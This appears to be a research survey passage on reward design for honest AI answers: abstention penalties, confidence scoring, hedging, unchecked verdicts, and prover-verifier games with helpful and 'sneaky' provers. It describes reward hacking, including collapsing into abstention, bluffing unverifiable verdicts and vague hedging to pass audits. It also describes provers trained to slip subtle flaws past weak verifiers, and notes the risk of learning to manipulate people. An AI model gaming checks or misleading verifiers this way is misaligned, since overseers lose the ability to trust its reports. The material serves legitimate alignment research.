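Che and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them lost points. On 500 questions the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of them right. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A seven-billion-parameter model, in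 a single run, also collapsed within ten steps, but it began answering again after about 6,000 more. The collapse may therefore be reversible with enough training, though few developers would continue that long after a model stopped answering.

Group normalisation caps the effect of a large penalty, and it also moves the threshold. If a group of eight contains one answer and seven abstentions, a right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, however large *k* is. The threshold is therefore 0.5 where answers are rare, whatever the designer intended. When 10% of answers are audited, even the penalty of 99 can't restore a threshold of 0.9.

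These results are compatible with TruthRL's. TruthRL used *k* = 1, for which the threshold is 0.5. Before training, its Llama model with documents was right slightly more often than wrong, so answering didn't lose points on average, whereas the models in *KARL* gave many more wrong answers than right ones.

A policy can also get stuck almost never abstaining. On open-ended mathematics problems, Jha and colleagues' small model abstained 0.03% of the time before reinforcement learning, and training with an abstention reward of −0.25 did not raise that rate because the model produced too few abstentions to reinforce. When Jha and colleagues first trained the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers read "I don't know", it abstained on 39% of the problems after reinforcement learning, but its share of correct answers dropped from 46% to 35%.

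### Repairs that depend on difficulty

Several repairs make the reward for abstaining depend on how hard the question is for the current model. Gao and colleagues give right answers 1 and errors −1. Abstaining earns −1 if any answer in the group was right and 1 if none was. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward, which gives no advantage to abstaining over guessing and so lets the model explore what it knows. In the second stage, all the questions use the new reward.

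With the repair, the Llama model's right answers on the short factual questions it trained on rose from 38.7% to 42.7%, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 16.7%. The three-level reward gave fewer of both, with 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong, so which is better depends on how much harm an error does. The repair also encourages the model to answer when it is unlikely to be right. A model with a 10% chance of being right has a 57% chance of at least one right answer in a group of eight, and in those groups abstaining scores as badly as an error.

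Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use a graded version. They keep the three-level reward, compute the normalised advantages as usual, and then add to each abstention's advantage

1 − 2 × (share of attempted answers in the group that were right)

This adds 1 when every attempt failed, 0 when half succeeded, and −1 when all succeeded. Putting the same quantity directly into the reward lowered accuracy by 0.76 points, because it raised the group's mean on hard questions, which weakened the signal from the rare correct answers. The gains were modest, and a score combining the precision and recall of abstentions improved on 17 of 31 test sets in a single training run.

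The search-agent study estimates each question's difficulty before training, from the success rate *p* of an agent that never abstains. The basic reward for abstaining is then 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of success is above 50%. Setting γ to 0.2 lowers that threshold to about 25%, which discourages agents from abstaining too readily. A further term cuts the reward when a batch contains more abstentions than expected. For agents that had first seen demonstrations, γ = 0.2 raised accuracy on attempted questions from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed abstention reward of 0.2 did worse on both measures, at 64.9% and 48.8%.

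All three methods need a gold label for every training question, or something close to one. If audits were rare, a designer wouldn't know whether any answer in the group was right, and would have to estimate difficulty from a small audited sample.

### Scoring confidence instead

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training altogether. The policy answers every question and reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Its score is

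α × *Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used, and it is highest on average when *c* equals the true chance *q*. A policy that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 gets 0.79 from this part of the score, while one that reports 1 gets 0.70. The developer applies Chow's threshold only after training, by showing an answer when *c* exceeds *k* / (1 + *k*) and "I don't know" otherwise.

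The weight α has to be greater than 1. Without the first term, which α multiplies, a policy with a 40% chance of being right would earn 0.76 on average by reporting 0.4, but 1 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting 0. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.56 on average and the deliberate error still earns 1.

On the kind of mixture that had caused the collapse, the share of questions the small model answered rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, the researchers used a small trained component to read the model's confidence from its internal state, and did not test confidence stated in words, which is what a user would see.

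Scored confidence also works better with partial audits. If the developer scores *c* only on a random sample of answers and gives the others a fixed amount, the best report is still *q* at any audit rate. The term for being right is still vulnerable to partial audits, because an unaudited wrong answer would receive the full α.

### Hedging and the price of detail

Hedging is harder to score than abstaining because a hedged answer is still an answer. "Short courses of ibuprofen are often well tolerated" would pass almost any audit but gives the patient on lisinopril very little information. Kalai and colleagues note that their scheme doesn't cover hedging, leaving out details or asking questions as ways to signal uncertainty.

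Hedging emerged during training in experiments on retrieval-checked rewards. Chen and colleagues compared their all-or-nothing reward with VeriScore, which splits a response into claims and scores how many of them the retrieved documents support. The policy trained on VeriScore drifted towards broad, trivially true statements and true facts unrelated to the question. When a model judged responses to general requests, the VeriScore policy's win rate fell from 54.7% to 42.2%, while the policy trained on the all-or-nothing reward kept a win rate of 53.9%.

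The all-or-nothing reward can also lead to hedging. When the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy wrote short, uninformative answers that contained little to contradict. At the setting they chose, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Counting correct claims is a better test for hedging than measuring the share of claims that are correct, because a policy can raise that share by deleting anything doubtful.

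Even a count gives a vague claim the same weight as a precise one. One way to reward detail is to credit a claim for the possibilities it rules out. If a claim narrows *N* equally likely possibilities to *n*, a right claim scores log₂(*N* / *n*) and a wrong one loses *k* times that amount. Suppose the question is in which year of the twentieth century a drug first went on sale. Naming the correct year narrows 100 possibilities to 1 and scores 6.64, naming the correct decade scores 3.32, and "in the twentieth century" scores 0. The table gives average scores for a policy that is 60% sure of the year and 95% sure of the decade.

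| Claim | Every right claim earns 1, *k* = 1 | Priced by detail, *k* = 0 | Priced by detail, *k* = 1 | Priced by detail, *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year | 0.20 | 3.99 | 1.33 | −19.93 |
| The decade | 0.90 | 3.16 | 2.99 | 1.66 |
| The century | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all claims earn equal credit, the empty claim scores best. If more detailed claims earn more credit and failed checks carry no penalty, the policy does best by guessing the year. Adding a penalty favours the decade, the most specific answer the policy can give with confidence. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration, in which a model gives the most useful response that it is at least *t* confident in. The threshold adjusted for audits applies here too. With 10% audits, a penalty of 9 acts like *k* = 0, so the policy would guess the year.

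Most claims in a research report, unlike dates and doses, have no natural list of alternatives. For these claims, a designer can write down the questions an answer ought to settle, such as whether a two-week course is safe for people taking lisinopril. A verifier then scores each question 1 if the answer settles it correctly, −*k* if it settles it wrongly and 0 if it leaves it open. "Often well tolerated" leaves the question open and scores 0, as an abstention would. The scheme depends on a strict verifier. Che and colleagues note that their confidence scores also become less reliable if a judge gives credit to hedged text. And someone has to choose the questions, because otherwise the policy may gain by avoiding the hard ones.

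### Verdicts that a check cannot confirm

Some definite verdicts can escape checking as easily as vague ones. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether a short Python program was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the program failed, which a checker could confirm. Tests can reveal a bug, but they can't fully confirm that a program is correct. The reward was *b* for answering "correct", which was not checked, and *r* for answering "buggy" with an input that made the program fail.

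On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. The honest verdict earns *r* only if the model finds a failing input, which happens with probability *p*. So honesty pays when

*p* × *r* / *b* > 1

Chow's rule has the same form. Adding *k* to every score in the abstention scheme gives *k* for abstaining, 1 + *k* for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so "I don't know" takes the place of the unchecked option. In the paper's test on school mathematics, a model that got 70.1% of its answers right should stop answering when *k* exceeds about 2.3. Both runs with *k* at about 9 collapsed into saying "I don't know", while one with *k* at about 3 kept answering.

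Across seven set-ups with models of up to about four billion parameters, including small logic puzzles, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in a collapse of honesty. Just below 1, the outcome depended on how quickly the model improved, which Bottman and Oblomkov call a race between bluffs crowding out honest attempts and those attempts getting better. On the easier logic puzzles, at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs first became less honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because training had raised *p* from 0.77 to about 0.87 and so lifted the ratio above 1. In control runs that rewarded the honest verdict at random with the same starting average, improvement did not increase the reward, and every run below 1 collapsed. The collapsed models still contained the information needed to answer honestly, since a simple classifier fitted to the model's activations before training could still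 tell the two kinds of puzzle apart.

Raising *r* too far also causes problems. At a ratio of 2, the two code models called correct programs correct about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, one model's rate fell from 80% to 45% and the other's from 74% to 52%, because the tendency to answer "buggy" had spread to programs with no bug. The paper suggests starting with a large reward and cutting it once the model has become good at finding evidence. On harder logic puzzles, three runs on this schedule stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92, measured with the original model's *p*. Runs that trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%.

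Answer B's admission that it "found no solid evidence" is a verdict of this kind, since an auditor can refute it by finding a study but can't easily confirm it. If that admission earns a reward of *b*, and half of the policy's attempts to find and cite a relevant study would pass an audit, a supported finding has to earn more than 2*b*. Otherwise the policy earns more by reporting that it found nothing, whether or not it looked.

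## Training a strong model to convince a weak verifier

Most of the checks described so far stay fixed while the policy learns, so any fault they miss can spread. Prover-verifier games train the checker too. A strong model, the prover, writes answers, and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, including wrong ones the prover wrote to fool it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with small networks and toy problems. Kirchner and colleagues applied it to language models in July 2024.

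### Who commits first

The game borrows from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory in which a trusted verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it can't trust. In the version by Anil and colleagues, each question has a yes or no answer and the prover sends one message. The verifier's reward depends on giving the right answer. The prover's reward depends on getting a "yes", whatever the truth:

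verifier's loss = −log(probability the verifier gives to the right answer)

prover's loss = −log(probability the verifier gives to "yes")

The prover and the verifier both gain from a convincing message when the true answer is yes, but their interests conflict when it is no. Suppose the question is whether the medical literature supports a claim about ibuprofen. The prover can point to the supporting passage if there is one, but otherwise it can only look for a passage that seems to support the claim.

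The outcome depends on the order in which the two sides fix their strategies, which is separate from the order in which they speak. Anil and colleagues analysed eight orders, which fall into four groups.

| Order | Is a complete and sound protocol always an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits first, before seeing the question | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
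| Both commit at once, before seeing the question | Yes | No | Each side ignores the other |
| Prover commits first, then the verifier, before seeing the question | No | No | Messages carry no information |
| Verifier commits after seeing the question | No | No | Verifier just outputs the answer |

Suppose the verifier commits first to opening the cited passage and accepting only if it states the claim. The prover then does best to cite a passage that states the claim wherever one exists, because the verifier accepts nothing else. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to its habits, and any difference between its messages for true and false claims helps the verifier reject the false ones. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that reveal nothing, a failure Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone". If both commit at once, a prover that sends noise and a verifier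 that ignores all messages can also be stable, since neither gains by changing alone. If the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the question, it can simply output the answer without learning a method for checking other questions.

In a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, the prover responds as well as it can to the verifier's rule, and the verifier has chosen the best rule given how the prover will respond. The main theorem is that, when the verifier commits before seeing the question, a protocol is such an equilibrium exactly when it is complete and sound. A complete and sound protocol is stable because the verifier makes no errors and the prover can't get it to accept more often. If a protocol isn't complete and sound, the verifier can switch to a rule that is, and the prover will respond with correct proofs. This assumes that such a rule exists and that the verifier can use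 it.

Anil and colleagues tested the idea on images made of a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue squares. Each image contained one plus sign, and the question was whether the plus was a particular colour. The verifier could process only part of the image, so it relied on the prover for a location to check. The prover learned to send the location of the plus when the answer was yes and the location of the most misleading patch when it was no.

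A verifier can score well in training without checking anything if it learns to spot a habit of the prover that happens to accompany wrong answers. To rule this out, the researchers froze the verifier, then either kept training the prover against it or adjusted the messages directly to win acceptance. The verifier still accepted every true case, and at least 99% of the cases it accepted were true. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover also accepted every true case, but it had no resistance to false messages.

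### The version for language models

Kirchner and colleagues replaced yes-or-no questions with school mathematics problems. The prover π writes a solution to problem *x*, and the verifier *v* gives the solution a score between 0 and 1. For a prover from a family of models *H*, the strict forms of completeness and soundness are:

completeness: for every *x*, π(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1

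soundness: for every prover π′ in *H* and every *x*, if π′(*x*) is wrong, then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0

A single model plays both the honest prover and the attacker, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. Under the theory, a solution that fits the role must always earn more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, a higher verifier score must earn more.

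Under these conditions, Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar theorem with looser assumptions about the rewards. If the protocol is complete and sound, the helpful prover already has the highest possible reward, the sneaky prover can't do better than a wrong solution with a score of 0, and the verifier makes no mistakes, so nobody gains by changing strategy. Conversely, at any equilibrium the helpful prover must solve every problem correctly, because otherwise it could earn more by switching to a right solution. The verifier must also give every wrong solution a score of 0, because otherwise the sneaky prover would switch to one that scored higher.

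The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution to any problem. Language models can't, and nothing guarantees that training will find an equilibrium.

### The training loop

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main run the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The researchers added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set of school mathematics questions and split the total in half, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. Each round had three steps:

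1. Train a fresh copy of the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, so that right solutions score higher than wrong ones. At first the solutions come from the untrained prover. In later rounds, provers from earlier rounds supply some of them, half right and half wrong.
2. Train a fresh copy of the prover by reinforcement learning against this verifier, choosing the helpful or the sneaky role at random for each problem.
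3. Stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's right ones, and add the new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

The verifier therefore commits first in each round, as the theorem requires, and only its training data changes between rounds. A trick that worked in one round appears among the wrong solutions the verifier trains on in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

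OpenAI published an example of how the tricks changed. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In round 1 the sneaky prover set out the steps correctly and then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3 it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and the father 75. The arithmetic in the second solution is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to catch the error.

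### Why convincingness alone is a bad reward

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards for the prover. Suppose the prover drafts four solutions to one problem, with the verifier scores below. (The verifier's raw scores in training can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.)

| Draft | Verifier's score | Signed reward, helpful | Signed reward, sneaky | Gated reward, helpful | Gated reward, sneaky | Score alone |
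|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong, with a subtle flaw | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right but muddled | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, with an obvious flaw | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The signed reward, which worked best, subtracts the group's average score, here 0.5, from each draft's score. A draft above the average gets the difference as a reward if it fits the role and as a penalty if it doesn't. Every draft below the average gets −1, whether or not it fits the role. This breaks the theory's condition that drafts that fit the role always get a higher reward. For example, a correct solution from the helpful prover that scores just below the average gets −1, while an incorrect one that scores 0.2 above it gets −0.2. The researchers deliberately chose this to prioritize convincingness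 over correctness in training.

The gated reward, which is the verifier's score if the draft fits the role and a flat −2 otherwise, follows the theory more closely but trained worse verifiers in practice. In the table, an obviously wrong draft gives the sneaky prover −1, while either right draft gives it −2, so the prover gains by being wrong even before it is convincing. In the experiment, the sneaky prover's accuracy collapsed quickly, while the verifier's scores for its drafts rose slowly.

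Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers then drifted into different styles, and that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. With the gated reward, a very small classifier could easily tell the two provers' solutions apart throughout training. With the signed reward, it could do this by the end of the first round, but in the last round it did no better than chance. The comparison isn't quite fair to the gated reward, because the researchers tuned the mix of old and new solutions for the signed one.

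The remaining option is to reward the prover with the verifier's score alone, without roles or gold labels. This is how training on a reward model usually works. Here the subtly flawed draft's reward is 1.0 above the group's average, so training reinforces it along with the correct, clear one. Once the prover finds a kind of wrong solution that scores as well as correct ones, the reward no longer favors correct solutions. In each round, the researchers let training run until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, then gave those solutions to the next verifier as examples.

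The verifiers became harder to fool this way, and the prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds. But when people judged solutions from three of the rounds, their accuracy didn't change significantly. That test was part of a flawed pilot study, so it is weak evidence either way.

### What people could judge

In the main human study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was right, and they gave 15,983 verdicts in total. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model, so a rise in their accuracy can't come from the model getting more problems right. The researchers dropped four contractors who did no better than chance. They also dropped problems that a model always solved or never solved, about a third of the total, so the results mostly concern problems of medium difficulty for the model.

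When the prover was trained on correctness alone, the contractors checked its solutions more slowly and less accurately at step 3,000 than at the start, and did worse still at step 7,000. The solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and many of the later solutions were unintelligible. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, which is where users most need to check its work.

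Over the rounds of the game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, they judged them as well as they had judged the starting model's solutions, although the prover now solved many more problems. The prover's own accuracy rose about half as much as it did with training on correctness alone. Later work such as *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by having a separate model rewrite the solutions.

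The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from the pilot, in which ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions started fairly high and fell with each round. Practice would have raised their accuracy, but fatigue could explain the fall. GPT-4's ratings are consistent with the contractors' results. When it rated the validity of small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the worst portion's rating stayed very low, because the sneaky prover had learned to put one flaw in an otherwise sound solution.

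### How weak the verifier should be

Training went much the same way when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. The prover got worse at mathematics and wrote solutions full of empty phrases, including a solution that answered the question about Shawna's father in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round.

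Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They also can't rule out poorly chosen settings, since they tuned the mix of solutions only for the verifier a thousandth of the prover's size.

Within the range of sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers tested this by training new provers that had only the sneaky role, using each of the three rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Against one a thousandth of the prover's size, some attacks kept working until the fifth round. These attacks were limited, and a longer or different one might succeed.

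### What the method needs

Kirchner and colleagues needed a gold label for every training problem, both to train the verifier and to decide whether the prover had fitted its role. This was easy for school mathematics, where each problem has one known answer. They expect the method to work wherever there is a finite set of possible final answers, but they tested it on only one fairly easy dataset. They suggest training where labels exist and hoping that the clearer style carries over to areas without them, but they didn't test this.

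The prover and the verifier also read the same problem, so the verifier lacked skill but not information. A claim about drug safety is different, because the evidence lies in sources the verifier may not see. Even if the verifier could read them in full, someone would have to label enough answers to train it, probably through deep audits.

The game also deliberately trains a model to mislead. In Kirchner's version, the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts. Hammond and Adam-Day warn in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) that a model trained to persuade weaker AI systems could also become better at manipulating people.

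### Verifiers that are sound by design

Kirchner's experiment measured soundness by attacking the verifier and counting failures. For some problems, though, people can write a verifier and prove that it never accepts a wrong answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to satisfy such a verifier.

A self-proving model gives an answer and then a proof of it. Suppose that, over the usual run of questions, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε. If the chance of accepting a wrong answer is never more than δ, whatever the question and the prover, then

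P(answer is right) ≥ 1 − δ − ε

The model is wrong at most ε + δ of the time, because a wrong answer either fails the check, which happens at most ε of the time, or passes it, which happens at most δ of the time. A guarantee about individual answers is more useful, since high average accuracy doesn't assure a user that a particular answer is correct. A sound verifier provides this guarantee by rejecting any incorrect output with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever model produced it, including future ones.

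The test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 92 and 78 the answer is 2. The proof consists of two more numbers, −11 and 13, for which

−11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2

The verifier confirms that the sum equals 2 and checks that 2 divides both 92 and 78. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 2. The verifier doesn't have to find the divisor.

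Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture by one of the paper's co-authors, gives the results.

| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

About 38% of the time, the model in the second row gave a correct answer that it couldn't prove. A designer who rewarded only proved answers would reject a lot of correct work, a failure of completeness. Showing the model the intermediate steps of the standard method for finding the divisor closed most of the gap between correct and proved answers.

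The model learned by imitating transcripts of successful proofs. The paper also describes a version without transcripts, in which the model generates its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that the verifier accepts. Paradise presents reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common practice, as an application of this idea, but notes that the verifiers it uses have rarely been provably sound. Tests that an incorrect program can pass, for example, are not provably sound. There is also no known formula for checking whether a trial's participants resemble the patient.

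### Letting the verifier ask questions

A prover that sends a single message can choose what the verifier sees. Hammond and Adam-Day study games in which the two exchange several messages. In complexity theory, such exchanges let a weak verifier check many more kinds of problems.

They also show a limit of the theorem from 2021. It holds when the prover's messages contain no randomness and the verifier mixes fixed rules. Without these restrictions, there are problems for which reaching the equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid protocol. One weakness of the original game is that it minimises average loss, so a verifier could be wrong every time about one rare kind of claim and hardly lose anything. Hammond and Adam-Day use the worst case instead. Let *E*₁ be the verifier's highest error rate on any single question whose true answer is yes, and *E*₀ the highest on any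 question whose true answer is no. Then

verifier's loss = *E*₁ + *E*₀

prover's loss = *E*₁ − *E*₀

With several messages and these losses, the equivalence holds again for any problem that has a valid proof system. But training on the worst case is much harder than training on the average, because a sample of questions may not include the worst case.

In their first experiment, a verifier had to decide whether two small networks of points and lines had the same structure. A verifier that could ask questions learned to answer almost perfectly by picking a point in one network and asking the prover for its match in the other. A verifier that received only a single message didn't improve, because this method requires asking a question.

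The second experiment was closer to practical use. GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, judged whether a Python program met its specification, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the question-and-answer protocol was about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Part of this gain probably came from a poor baseline. When the researchers changed the training method to stop verifiers from rejecting too much, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the protocols' average accuracy barely changed. The same change lowered the share of programs that every protocol got wrong in all ten attempts, which is the measure closest to the theory.

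Neither experiment trained on the worst-case loss, and Hammond and Adam-Day caution against reading the work as a guarantee of safety.

### People as verifiers who make mistakes

All these theorems treat the verifier as a program that carries out its checks correctly, but a person with 45 seconds may not. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (September 2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, include the reviewer's errors in their mathematical model. They study when a person's checks justify accepting an answer that a fixed model has already given, and they don't train anything.

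The reviewer asks for one piece of evidence at a time and checks it. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. Three numbers describe each check: *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the reviewer carries out the check correctly, *c* is the lowest chance that the reviewer does so, and *a* is the lowest chance that an honest model supplies adequate evidence. Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes, a false claim passes with probability at most

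*q̄* = 1 − *c* × (1 − *q*)

To accept a false claim at most a share δ of the time, the reviewer must require enough passed checks *n* that *q̄*ⁿ ≤ δ. This holds whatever the model says in reply. A true claim then passes with probability at least (*a* × *c*)ⁿ. Extra checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail by mistake.

Suppose a pharmacist repeatedly picks one of the five claims in answer A at random and checks it against its source. One claim is unsupported, so *q* is 0.8. The table sets δ at 5% and assumes the model always supplies the evidence.

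| Pharmacist checks correctly | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance that a fully supported answer survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 16 | 19% |
| 99% of the time | 14 | 87% |

The number of checks hardly changes, but the review is useful only if the reviewer is reliable enough. Long answers are harder to review. Zhang and colleagues calculate that for a conference schedule with 100 requirements, a reviewer who checks correctly 90% of the time needs more than 300 passed checks to reach the same 5%.

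Splitting up the work can still help. In one example, a person checks the product of two matrices. Redoing the whole multiplication is an exact check, but the person is assumed to do it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so the bound on false acceptance is 6.2%. Five short randomised checks with the same total effort lower the bound to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91.1% of the time. The comparison depends on assumed figures for mental effort, and the full multiplication would also be good enough if its assumed difficulty were halved.

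The reliability *c* has to hold for every check, even when the model presents its evidence in a way that makes checking harder, so an average success rate from a study wouldn't establish it. Zhang and colleagues did no experiments with people, so nobody knows what values of *c* are realistic.

They did run simulations without the formal checks, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the reviewer and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers. On 198 difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers that Sonnet was told to defend, and 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the reviewer was a smaller model. The difference could be due to chance.

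In ordinary use on the same questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right first answers unchanged and 15% of the wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

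## The accuracy lost when answers are trained to be legible

Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover against a weak verifier. According to OpenAI, it gained only half as much accuracy as a prover trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by training a model to give checkable answers a legibility tax. The term comes from a 2022 essay by Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper.

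*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, gives the two provers' final accuracies as 60% and 80%. If both accounts are right, the model started at about 40% and the legibility tax was about 20 points.

### Where the loss could come from

One possible cause of the lost accuracy is that a single reward trains the prover to be both correct and legible. The signed reward penalises a correct but muddled solution as heavily as an obviously wrong one, so if the prover can solve a hard problem only in a muddled way, training may suppress the only method that works.

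Accuracy may also fall because the same text serves as both working and proof. In rough working, a model can try several methods, backtrack and use shorthand, which may help it but make its solution harder to follow. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, cite analyses that trace part of the gains from reinforcement learning to the places where a model's wording differs most from what it would have written before that training. They also mention that GPT-6 Astra planned its moves in a set of puzzle games using an algebraic shorthand it had invented. Tidying up such working could remove some of what made it effective.

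The helpful and sneaky provers were also the same network given different prompts, so training it to write wrong solutions could have made it worse at writing correct ones. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this because the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. They evaluated the provers from the ends of rounds, so the measured loss of accuracy probably includes some of that fall.

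Giving a single model a private scratchpad might not completely separate its working from its proof. According to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), one reason a model's reasoning could become harder to monitor is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded output.

### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve problems without having to make its working legible, and training another to turn that working into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They train a solver on correctness alone and then freeze it. A translator receives the problem and the solver's working, and writes a proof for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator has to reach the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it also receives the correct answer and has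 to argue for a different one. The verifier and the translator train in turns for eight rounds, much as in the original game.

For each problem and role, the translator drafts four proofs. The trainer rescales the verifier's scores to show how many standard deviations each draft lies above or below the group's average, and then sets the reward:

| Draft | Faithful role, solver right | Faithful role, solver wrong | Sneaky role |
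|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't fit the role | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Fits the role, score at or below average | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Fits the role, score 0.4 above average | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Fits the role, score 1.4 above average | +1.4 | −1.4 | +1.4 |

The middle column discourages the translator from making the solver's mistakes look convincing. But a below-average draft loses even more, so when the solver is wrong, the best draft scores just above average. The translator's prompt doesn't indicate whether the solver was right, so the translator can learn to treat right and wrong solutions differently only if it can tell them apart.

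Kim and Lee prove a theorem about a simpler reward that keeps the two conditions of the 2024 theory. Fitting the role is always rewarded, and among drafts that fit, the more convincing one earns more. If the verifier commits first, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every right answer from the translator and rejects every wrong answer from any source.

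The proof resembles the 2024 one but adds a step showing that if the faithful translator changed the solver's answer, it could earn more by restoring it. Unlike the 2024 theorem, this one doesn't require the answers to be right. When the solver is wrong, the translator passes on the wrong answer and the verifier rejects it. The practical reward violates both conditions, since some fitting drafts get the same −2 as drafts that don't fit, and a convincing translation of a wrong solution loses reward.

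The experiment used 16,000 school math problems from the GSM8K-Aug dataset, half for the solver and translator and half for the verifier. The solver and translator were 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, and the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Translator | 56.9% |
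| Single prover in a re-run of the 2024 game | 22.3% |

The translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer, and the translator kept that answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The result shows that proofs can be rewritten without losing accuracy, but it doesn't show that the rewritten proofs are easier to check.

The re-run of the older game is also a weak baseline. It achieved only 27% of the improvement that came from training on correctness, compared with half in the original, and it used far smaller models and a different training algorithm. Its prover wrote the proof without working through the problem first, which Kim and Lee accept could be another main cause of the tax. They didn't test a single model that works through the problem privately before writing a proof, so it isn't clear that a second network is necessary.

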